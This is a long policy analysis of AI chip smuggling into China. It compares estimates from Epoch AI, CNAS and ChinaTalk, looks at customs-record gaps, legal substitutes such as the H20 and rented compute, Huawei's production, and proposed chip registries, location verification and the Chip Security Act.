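Epoch AI gives two versions of its detection range. The main text has 10–80% with a median of 25%, while a note has 10–60% with a median of 24.5%. The model probably uses the note's figures, because they fit a lognormal distribution, the kind it uses for vendor numbers. The median of a lognormal distribution is the geometric mean of the two ends of the interval, which is 24.5% for 10–60% and 28.3% for 10–80%. The difference hardly affects the central estimate, but a range up to 80% would make low totals more likely.

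Nobody can calculate the detection rate for smuggled chips directly, because the total number smuggled is unknown. Epoch AI bases its range partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). It considers these crimes more similar to chip smuggling than drug trafficking is, because chip smugglers also commit financial fraud. Catching a repeat offender can also expose years of earlier transactions, while seizing a parcel of drugs usually doesn't.

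The comparison with tax is imperfect because a tax authority knows who its taxpayers are and can demand their accounts, whereas American officials have much less power over a trading company in Bangkok and almost none over its customers in China, where selling the controlled chips is legal. If smuggling is detected at half the rate of tax evasion, or about 12%, the median from the diversion cases doubles to about 1.1 million, which is still within the interval from the resale count. At a detection rate of 5%, the total would be about 2.6 million, which is hard to reconcile with the number of vendors unless many buyers bypass them.

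The detection rate may also be higher, because large schemes need many people and vendors have to advertise to find customers. A single rate for schemes of every size doesn't account for this. A d of 25% implies three hidden H100-equivalents for each visible one, and the visible ones come mostly from two enormous cases. If enormous schemes are the easiest to notice, the ratio of hidden to visible chips is probably lower than three to one.

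When a reporter uncovers an old smuggling scheme, the detection rate goes up but the number of smuggled chips stays the same. A model that assumes a fixed detection rate will instead raise its estimate of the total by several times the size of the discovery. This makes the allegations that have surfaced since April hard to interpret.

Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips. That would remove almost 40% of the alleged total and reduce the 600,000 in the table to about 430,000. But two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. The Information has also alleged that a network with ties to Megaspeed moved about 240,000 restricted chips into China. Reuters could not verify this, according to Outlook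 India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. The chips may overlap with those already on the list. If the allegation is true and there is no overlap, the known cases would add up to roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents. In that case, either far more than 25% of smuggling has been detected, or the true total is well above 660,000.

### Other estimates

CNAS produced the first detailed estimate, a median of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. It modelled smuggling through shell companies that buy small quantities from resellers and through real cloud companies that buy large quantities and pass some of them on. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, added a simulation for 2025. The table gives the medians in H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in brackets.

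| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | not covered | not covered |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, taken from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

The 2024 figures for CNAS and ChinaTalk are based on the same chips, but ChinaTalk counts each one as an H100, while Epoch AI adjusts for CNAS's assumption that about a third were slower A100s. Much of the remaining disagreement also comes from different assumptions about which chips smugglers carried. Epoch AI's 2025 median is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips but more than 50% higher in H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI assumes a larger share of B200s and similar models.

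The three estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI built on the CNAS method. A single case can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000 because of news of the Supermicro charges.

The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis gives a much higher figure, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to between 1.5 million and 2.1 million chips by dividing by the rated power of the chip alone. This leaves out the power a data centre needs for cooling, networking and other equipment. At the 1.5 kW per chip of xAI's Colossus cluster, 1.5 gigawatts would supply about a million H100s, which is inside Epoch AI's interval. SemiAnalysis has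 not published a chip count, so it isn't clear which conversion is right.

A third high figure, about two million smuggled chips, is probably a mistake. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* attributes it to Epoch AI, but Epoch AI's own median is 466,000 chips, and its *Geopolitics of AI* still listed the 660,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026.

### Comparing Malaysian and Chinese customs records

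Customs records offer a check that does not depend on what prosecutors and reporters find. A shipment from Malaysia to China should appear in both countries' statistics. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares the two. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

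Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction because the exporter has a reason to disguise the goods as they leave Malaysia, whereas the importer has less to fear from Chinese customs. In October 2026, Malaysian officials found 30 servers with advanced chips that the shipper had declared as "electronic components" (Reuters, *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*).

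But customs records also disagree for innocent reasons:

- Chinese customs generally attributes imports to the country that made them, while an exporter may declare only the first stop. If a Malaysian factory sells servers through Hong Kong, China can record an import from Malaysia and Malaysia an export to Hong Kong.
- The two countries may put the same machine in different product categories, such as servers and computer parts.
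- Goods that pass through a free trade zone may not enter Malaysia's export figures at all.
- Import values normally include freight and insurance, and export values don't.

The last of these usually adds only a few percent, far too little to explain a sixfold difference. The Hong Kong effect can be large. *China's customs BoP gap is not a customs problem*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that trade through Hong Kong traditionally pushed US figures for imports from China above China's own export figures. Such routing would explain the gap but would not rule out smuggling, since smugglers use Hong Kong too.

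Converting the $3.2 billion gap into a number of chips also requires assumptions about the servers and their prices. If every missing server held restricted chips in the same mix as the Supermicro servers, the gap would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the maker's prices, or 90,000 to 120,000 if the Chinese figures include the usual smuggling markup of 1.5 to 2 times. These amounts are 14–27% of Epoch AI's median estimate, which is plausible for one route among several.

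The $0.6 billion that Malaysia did record could also include some smuggling. Trade records in The New York Times' *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America’s best AI chips* show that a Malaysian manufacturer sent unlabelled, high-priced servers to China.

C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched individual records and identified 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that were diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The gap between the two countries' totals is about 240 times as large. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly and considers its result almost certainly too low.

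### What the estimates imply about enforcement

A high detection rate would not mean that enforcement kept chips out of China. The Supermicro servers count as detected, but the buyer may have been using the chips for months before anyone inspected them. Seizures do more to stop chips from arriving, but the known ones are small. The five cases that Malaysian customs has linked to one syndicate are worth a little over RM100 million (about $24 million). That is less than 1% of the customs gap, although the seizures and the gap come from different years.

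The growth in smuggling doesn't show that enforcement got worse. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power, measured in H100-equivalents, tripled between 2024 and 2025, but the number of chips rose by only about two-thirds, from 169,000 to 280,000. The rest of the increase came from faster chips, and the H20 ban gave Chinese buyers a new reason to look for smuggled ones. Nobody has estimated how many chips smugglers would have moved without monitoring. The list of cases omits failed attempts, and people who were deterred leave no record. Better enforcement could even inflate the estimates for a while by uncovering more cases.

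Some conclusions hold across the whole interval. Even the low end, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is more than seven times the 39,000 needed for a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP, so smuggling probably brought in enough computing power for several such runs. But the chips belong to many owners, and ChinaTalk questions how much of this hardware works well in large clusters without Nvidia's support. The high end, 1.6 million, is only about a third of the 5 million that Google alone holds, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Smuggling on any of these scales would leave China well behind the large American cloud companies.

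A monitor could estimate the detection rate by inspecting buyers at random. Suppose that 2,000 companies in the region own restricted chips and that ordinary investigations have found 20 of them to be smuggling. If inspectors pick 200 companies at random and find chips missing at 10, then about 100 of the 2,000 are probably smuggling, and ordinary investigations have caught about 20% of them. The inspectors would have to check that the machines work, because dummy servers like those in the Supermicro case would otherwise be counted as genuine ones.

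## Legal substitutes: permitted chips, rented computing and domestic production

Much of the response to the chip controls has been lawful. Chinese companies bought weaker chips that US rules allowed, rented stronger ones in other countries, and ordered from Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips supplied about a third of the AI computing power that China held at the end of 2025, and legal imports and domestic production supplied the rest. Rented computing is not included in that total. US officials have since closed some of these channels and reopened others, and demand seems to have shifted in response.

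### Chips designed to fit the limits

Three speeds largely determine what an AI chip is good for: how fast it calculates, how fast it reads its own memory (memory bandwidth) and how fast it exchanges data with other chips (interconnect bandwidth). Calculating speed usually limits training and memory bandwidth usually limits inference, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Interconnect bandwidth matters most when thousands of chips train one model together. Until April 2025, BIS never limited all three speeds at once, so Nvidia could reduce a speed that BIS limited and keep the others.

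In October 2022, BIS restricted chips that exceeded its limits on both calculating speed and interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800, which kept the calculating speed of the A100 and H100 but had slower links between chips. The A800's links ran at 400 gigabytes a second, against 600 for the A100. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that BIS thought such chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". A year after the original rule, BIS dropped interconnect bandwidth from the test.

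Under the 2023 test, a chip needs a licence if it exceeds a limit on either total performance or performance density, which is performance relative to the chip's size. The Bureau of Industry and Security added the density limit to prevent future workarounds. Without it, a customer could buy many small chips, each below the total performance limit, and join them together.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about a sixth of the computing power of an H200 but reads its memory faster than an H100. It was therefore good for inference but poorly suited to training. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, according to a filing by Nvidia (2025).

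| Date | What BIS limited | What it left free | Nvidia's chips for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Calculating speed combined with interconnect bandwidth | Calculating speed, if the links were slow | A800, H800 |
| October 2023 | Total performance and performance density | Memory and interconnect bandwidth | H20 |
| April 2025 | Memory and interconnect bandwidth as well | Chips that are slower on every count | RTX 6000D |

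Epoch AI estimates that China legally received about one million Nvidia chips in 2024, mostly H800s and H20s, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips. Nvidia's revenue from China rose from $5.8 billion in 2022 to $17.1 billion in 2024, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025), although that includes products other than AI chips.

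The limits still reduced the computing power that buyers got. If all one million chips had been H20s, they would have supplied about 170,000 H100-equivalents, hardly more than the 159,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in that year. The true figure is higher because some were H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. The 2022 limits therefore reduced Chinese buyers' computing power much less than the 2023 limits did.

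### The H20 episode

The licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 is the clearest test of whether buyers turn to smugglers when a legal channel closes. When it took effect in April 2025, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered about $18 billion worth of H20s since the start of the year. Nvidia sold only $4.6 billion worth in the quarter that ended on 27 April, and took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025). The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips into China in the next three months.

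In July the Trump administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales again, but by then Beijing was steering buyers elsewhere. IFP reports that Chinese regulators banned imports of the H20 and the RTX 6000D, ostensibly to promote domestic chips. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in its third quarter, roughly 1% of the level before the licence requirement.

The sequence fits the idea that the ban pushed buyers towards smugglers, but there are several reasons to doubt that it explains most of the $1 billion:

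- There is no comparable figure for the three months before the ban, so nobody knows how much smuggling rose.
- The alleged Supermicro shipments fall within these three months, but the intermediary had been buying servers since 2024, before the licence requirement.
- Nvidia's much faster B200 was becoming widely available at about this time. A buyer who wanted B200s for training would have looked for them even if the H20 had stayed legal.
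- Washington and Beijing were in a tariff war, and the H20 reversal was itself part of their truce, according to Fortune (2025). Chinese companies had reason to stock up on any American hardware they could get.

Epoch AI's higher smuggling estimate for 2025 can't settle the matter either, because its model assumes that Chinese vendors could sell more chips during the ban.

Even if the H20 restriction caused all of the reported smuggling, the smuggled chips were worth less than 25% of the value of the H20s Nvidia had sold in the previous quarter. Some of the remaining demand went to data centres abroad, and TechSpot describes a steady shift of Chinese AI training to offshore clusters after the restriction. The reopening of H20 sales doesn't clearly show whether lifting the restriction would reverse these effects, because Beijing's own ban kept most buyers away from the legal chips.

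### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could generally rent one. BIS had told companies that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Tan (2026) found in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that this applied even to data centres inside the United States, but that Chinese companies probably preferred other countries, where Washington has less power to collect intelligence.

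The known deals vary greatly in size. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Tan considers INF Tech's cluster far too small to train a new frontier model, which is true for the largest models. But if the chips were B200s, they would equal about 5,750 H100s, enough for a 10^25 FLOP run in about two months. Tencent's chips equal 37,500 H100s, close to the 39,000 needed for a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days.

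No public register of rentals exists, so it is uncertain how much computing Chinese customers rent. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, starts with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide between 2022 and 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't provide cloud services leaves about 16 million, and subtracting the chips that American AI labs use leaves about 11 million. After further deductions, about 9 million were available to rent. This is an upper limit, and there is no evidence that Chinese customers rent anywhere near that much.

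King counts about 670,000 H100-equivalents in reported deals and thinks the true figure is probably close to this floor. A ChinaTalk simulation gives about one million. A reasonable best range for now is 670,000 to one million, because a count of reported deals misses unreported ones. However, some reported contracts may cover data centres that are not yet running. Even the floor matches Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

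BIS closed much of this channel with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on calculating speed. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA. Under the earlier training-run assumptions, 750 H100s could perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days and would need about 15 months to reach 10^25.

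The limit applies to a data centre's Chinese customers combined, and to groups of data centres that share work. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that foreign data centres already providing "significant" computing to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems that only rank or recommend products and content. Online retailers and social media companies can therefore keep renting computing for that purpose, but the exemption also gives customers a reason to describe other work as recommendation.

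Exporters have to check who owns the data centre's customers. If the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. This leaves most of the monitoring to companies that earn money from the sale.

The rule may also be open to legal challenge. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit power over remote access, which suggests that it once doubted whether existing law was enough. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), but the Senate has not passed its version. The bill would also cover data centres inside the United States, which the November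 rule does not cover because it works through exports. Tan had warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American ones.

China's commerce ministry has promised countermeasures (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026). The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026), but Nvidia expects no loss because other customers are waiting for the same chips.

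### Domestic chips and their foreign parts

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, by the median estimate of Epoch AI. They amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of what Nvidia will ship. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor so that data can move quickly between the two.

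Before US controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Its estimate for 2026 divides Huawei's chips by the memory they use:

| Memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower, non-HBM memory that Chinese firms can make | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
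| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory. Half use slower memory, which Huawei appears to have chosen because HBM was scarce. It sells these chips for the first stage of inference, when a model processes the user's prompt and needs relatively little memory bandwidth. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output might stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028 would raise that share to only about 11% and cost more than $40 billion.

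Huawei has also relied on foreign factories for dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's calculations. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, found dies made by TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. US controls bar TSMC from making such dies for Huawei, which reportedly obtained them through intermediaries. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) responded with stricter checks for chip factories and packaging firms.

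Under the stricter November 2026 rule, factories and packaging firms now need a licence to transfer advanced chips unless the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that legitimate designers in some countries, including Israel, can't qualify as authorized and face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. Stricter checks usually stop more innocent customers as well as more intermediaries.

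Huawei's newer Ascend 950 relies more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and has two dies of about 400 square millimetres instead of two of about 665. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them because large dies are more likely to contain defects, especially on a less mature production line. SMIC probably has enough capacity for now. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei's dies need at most 20,000 wafers a month, while SMIC could make at least 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. Huawei can't turn extra dies into AI chips without enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

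### China's supply in 2026

In December 2025 President Trump reopened a legal channel by allowing sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. A January 2026 rule limits exports to half the number of chips shipped to US customers and requires testing in the United States, where the government collects a 25% tariff. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule would permit between 787,000 and one million H200s. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million, at about $27,000 each.

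According to one forecast from the first half of 2026, legal H200s would make up about 60% of the AI computing power China acquired that year. Huawei's domestic production would supply about 25%, and the rest would come from smuggled chips and Huawei chips made illegally abroad.

Beijing again held back the imports. In November about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China, and several large internet companies had each received only about 10,000, according to Reuters reporting carried in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China.

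Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $27,000 each, that would buy about 89,000 chips. If all ten approved Chinese companies received 10,000 chips, the total would be 100,000. Both estimates are crude, but they suggest that deliveries were far below the permitted number. The chips in Hong Kong would cost about $16 billion at the same price, so Nvidia either sold most of them in earlier quarters or has not yet counted them as revenue.

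The table combines these figures with earlier estimates. It assumes that smuggling continued at its 2025 level, for which there is no direct evidence, and it leaves out Chinese chip designers other than Huawei.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Share of chips in mainland China |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 880,000 | 60% |
| Smuggling | 480,000 | 33% |
| H200s delivered | 100,000 | 7% |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 | not counted |
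| Rented abroad | 670,000 to 1 million in total | not counted |

On these assumptions, Huawei supplied most of the new chips and hardly any were H200s. If Beijing let in the chips from Hong Kong, the H200's share would rise to about 34% and Huawei's would fall to 43%. The rented chips accumulated over several years, so they shouldn't be added to a single year's supply.

### Do the substitutes defeat the controls?

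Critics of the controls can point to several adjustments that kept computing available. Nvidia redesigned its chips within about a year of each new limit, and Chinese developers rented access to chips they could not import. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Tan. The controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to develop their own processors, and Beijing now restricts American chips to protect the market for domestic ones.

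Supporters can reply that every substitute is worse than buying the best chips directly. IFP calculates that a training cluster of H200s costs about 50% more than an equally powerful one built from newer Blackwell chips. Nvidia's B300 provides about 3.4 times as much computing speed per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 950DT, if the Ascend sells for the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes. Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese customers who rent may face queues, limited allocations and less freedom to customise their systems. According to King, China is projected to own less than 5% as much computing power as America in 2026.

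The totals favour the supporters, but they are a poor guide to how much computing a single developer can get. Tencent's contract in Japan alone would provide nearly enough for a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP. Controls that leave China with a small share of the world's chips can therefore slow its AI industry as a whole without preventing its richest companies from training large models.

The substitutes also differ in how easily a monitor can see them. Cloud providers can observe what their customers do and cut them off, although they generally say they don't look. US intelligence agencies can collect information from American providers about foreign users. None of this is possible with a Huawei chip in a Chinese data centre. Tan lists this loss of visibility among the arguments against restricting rental.

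Huawei can't quickly replace the rented chips, though. Even 670,000 H100-equivalents would take up three-quarters of its output for 2026, and its stock of foreign memory is running out. If BIS refuses most of the licences due by February, Chinese customers are more likely to turn to data centres in the United States, to foreign sites below the 750-chip limit, or to smugglers.

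## Chip registries and location checks

Export licences and customer vetting apply when a chip is sold. After that, monitors depend on occasional inspections, and in the Supermicro case an inspector arrived about seven months after the alleged shipments to China. Two proposed measures would track each chip for the rest of its working life. A registry would record its owner, and a location check would test whether it is still roughly where it should be.

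### How a registry works

A chip registry is a database with one entry per chip. The manufacturer creates the entry, and each later owner must report when it sells the chip, moves it to another site or scraps it. CNAS (2025) has proposed a similar system for controlled chips, in which BIS would use its existing powers to require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership.

A chip registry helps the monitor by recording the last known owner of every missing chip. An evader who diverts registered chips must account for them with a sale on paper or a report that they were scrapped, and the monitor can check either record. Suppose 5% of chips fail each year in honest data centres. An owner of 10,000 chips who has 500 real failures and also reports 2,000 diverted chips as broken would show a failure rate of 25%. The monitor could also ask for the broken chips back.

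A chip registry depends on the reports it receives, and small resellers in a chain have little reason to send them. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) therefore recommends that one body know the intended location of every chip and check that location, however often the chip changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

### Timing a chip's reply

Modern AI chips contain a private key, a secret number that lets a chip prove its identity without revealing the number itself. In a location check, a "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message. The chip signs a reply with its key, and the server verifies the signature and measures how long the exchange took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

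d ≤ v × (t − t₀) / 2

Here t is the round-trip time, t₀ is the time the chip needs to reply, and v is the signal's speed. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre. A round trip of 10 ms allows at most 5 ms in each direction, so the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server, or within 1,000 km if the signal went through fibre. If the chip also took 2 ms to reply, the fibre limit falls to 800 km.

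| Round trip | Limit at the speed of light | Limit in fibre | Limit in fibre, with a 2 ms processing delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 750 km | 500 km | 300 km |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km | 800 km |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km | 1,800 km |

A cautious monitor would rely on the speed-of-light column, because the other two depend on assumptions about the route and the hardware. That column is often good enough for export controls. Kuala Lumpur is nearly 1,900 km from Hainan, the nearest part of China, so a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 12 ms can't be in China. For a server in Bangkok, which is a little over 800 km from the Chinese border, the limit is about 5 ms.

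The method can prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away. A slow network makes a chip look farther away than it is, but nothing can make it look closer than the speed of light allows. Network problems therefore cause false alarms but don't hide diverted chips.

GPS is a poor alternative because satellite signals often can't get through data centre walls and an evader can fake them, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. The same article cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide. CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the checks, says about 50. A round trip through 50 miles (80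 km) of fibre takes only 0.8 ms, so a check that precise needs a nearby server and very little unexplained delay.

Location checks don't seem to need new hardware, since researchers have already demonstrated them on Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. But CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", and its preferred scheme also includes physical inspections to follow up leads.

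### What an evader would have to do instead

Tracking has already changed smugglers' behaviour, if the allegations in one US complaint are true. The complaint alleges that smugglers told associates to "check for trackers" before rerouting servers, CryptoRank reported in August 2025. Smugglers can remove any tracker they find in a shipment, but a chip's identity is part of the chip, so they need a different way to evade checks on it.

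The simplest way to evade location checks is to let diverted chips go silent. The monitor can't tell where a silent chip is, but knows that it has stopped responding, when it last responded and who owned it then. If the Supermicro servers had been under such a scheme, their silence could have alerted the monitor in spring 2025. Dummy machines would not have helped the evaders in December, because they don't hold the right keys.

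Chips that have not been diverted may also fail to answer a location check, for instance because their owner stores them as spares or runs them on a network with no outside connection. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 sites, of which 20 have diverted their chips, and 5% of the other 980 fail to answer for reasons like these. The monitor gets 20 real alarms and 49 false ones. The alarms achieve little unless inspectors follow them up, since the diverted chips are already gone. Inspectors would have 69 sites to visit instead of 1,000, and would find a violation at nearly three in ten of them.

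Evaders may also try to extract a chip's private key. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider this the main security problem, because someone with the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Extraction takes expertise and access to the hardware, and if every chip has its own key, the evader has to repeat the work for each one. The speed of light still limits how quickly a reply can arrive, so the evader would also need to keep equipment in the permitted country, where inspectors could find it.

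A flaw shared by a whole generation of chips would make the attack much cheaper. Resellers are unlikely to find one, but a state might. Scher and Thiergart, who focus on well-resourced states, think chips need better protection against tampering before an international agreement could rely on remote checks. They suggest that inspectors could do the checking right away by counting chips and installing cameras, if states let them in. Location checks are therefore more promising for catching smugglers than for verifying agreements between rival governments.

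Evaders can also use chips that the scheme doesn't cover, such as older ones or Huawei's. A location check also doesn't show who is using a chip. For example, a Chinese company can rent computing in Malaysia without moving any chip from its registered location.

### Licences that expire

Under a time-limited licence, each chip would need fresh permission from a licensing authority every few weeks or months and would slow down or stop when the permission lapsed. An owner who cut off contact with the authority would therefore lose some or all use of the chip. This is a hardware-enabled mechanism, meaning a feature built into a chip that reports on or limits its use and resists tampering by the owner.

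The length of the licence would limit how much computing an evader gets from each diverted chip. On the assumptions used earlier, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,900 H100s for 90 days. The evader would need about 11,700 chips if they stopped working after 30 days, or about 25,000 if they stopped after two weeks. The evader would also have to buy a new set of chips for the next run.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, plans to introduce a bill next year that would require a licence to operate advanced processors. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Foreign buyers have good reason to dislike the idea, because a fault at the licensing authority could stop thousands of innocent customers' chips, and a government could withhold renewals in an unrelated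 dispute. The feature would also have to work on chips whose owners are trying to disable it, which is harder than getting a reply from chips whose owners cooperate.

### Few factories, many old chips

A registry has to start with a complete list of chips, which is easier to compile because production is concentrated. TSMC made more than 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, so a monitor could register most AI chips at a few factories before anyone sells them. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is so narrow. But Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies, so a factory's records can name the wrong customer.

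Chips that owners already have are much harder to bring into the scheme. By King's count, all manufacturers together sold 20 million H100-equivalents between 2022 and 2025. Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei's 2026 output equals less than 4% of Nvidia's implies that Nvidia will ship more than 22 million this year. If it ships as many next year, at least 64 million H100-equivalents would predate a requirement that took effect at the end of 2027. At the same pace, newer chips would take about three more years to outnumber the older ones.

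AI Frontiers quotes a former Intel firmware engineer who thinks Nvidia could enable location checks with a software update without much work, since the chips already have the necessary hardware. But owners would have to install the update, and the holders of smuggled chips in China have no reason to.

Some older chips may never get the feature. Nvidia's monitoring software runs on its three latest generations, Hopper (which includes the H100 and H200), Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but it verifies a chip's identity cryptographically only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The software doesn't cover the A100, released in 2020. In simulations of an evader who trains a model across many small sites, Rahman found that the A100 was often the best choice because it is cheap and plentiful and has a lot of memory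 for its speed.

This advantage shrinks as the chips age. Chips fail, and spare parts become scarce. If chip efficiency keeps improving at its recent rate, after five years the old chips will use over four times as much power as new ones for the same computing, which costs more and makes the site easier to notice. Unregistered chips would probably also become more expensive as they got rarer. But an evader who needs only one or two large training runs may finish before any of this matters.

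### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill now close to passage in the US Congress, would require some form of tracking. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in the House in May 2025, and a committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The committee's text gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent to foreign countries or transferred within them.

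In addition to timed replies, a July 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee (2025) lists on-site audits, certifications by US-headquartered companies that keep control of their chips, and other methods that the Secretary approves. How much the Act would hinder smugglers therefore depends on which methods the Commerce Department chooses.

Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the audits need only be "periodic", which would let owners prepare for them. Rehman has no legal training, and nothing in the quoted passage prevents surprise visits. Still, the dummy servers in the Supermicro case are a good reason to require surprise visits.

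Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law. The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

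### Nvidia's tracking software

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

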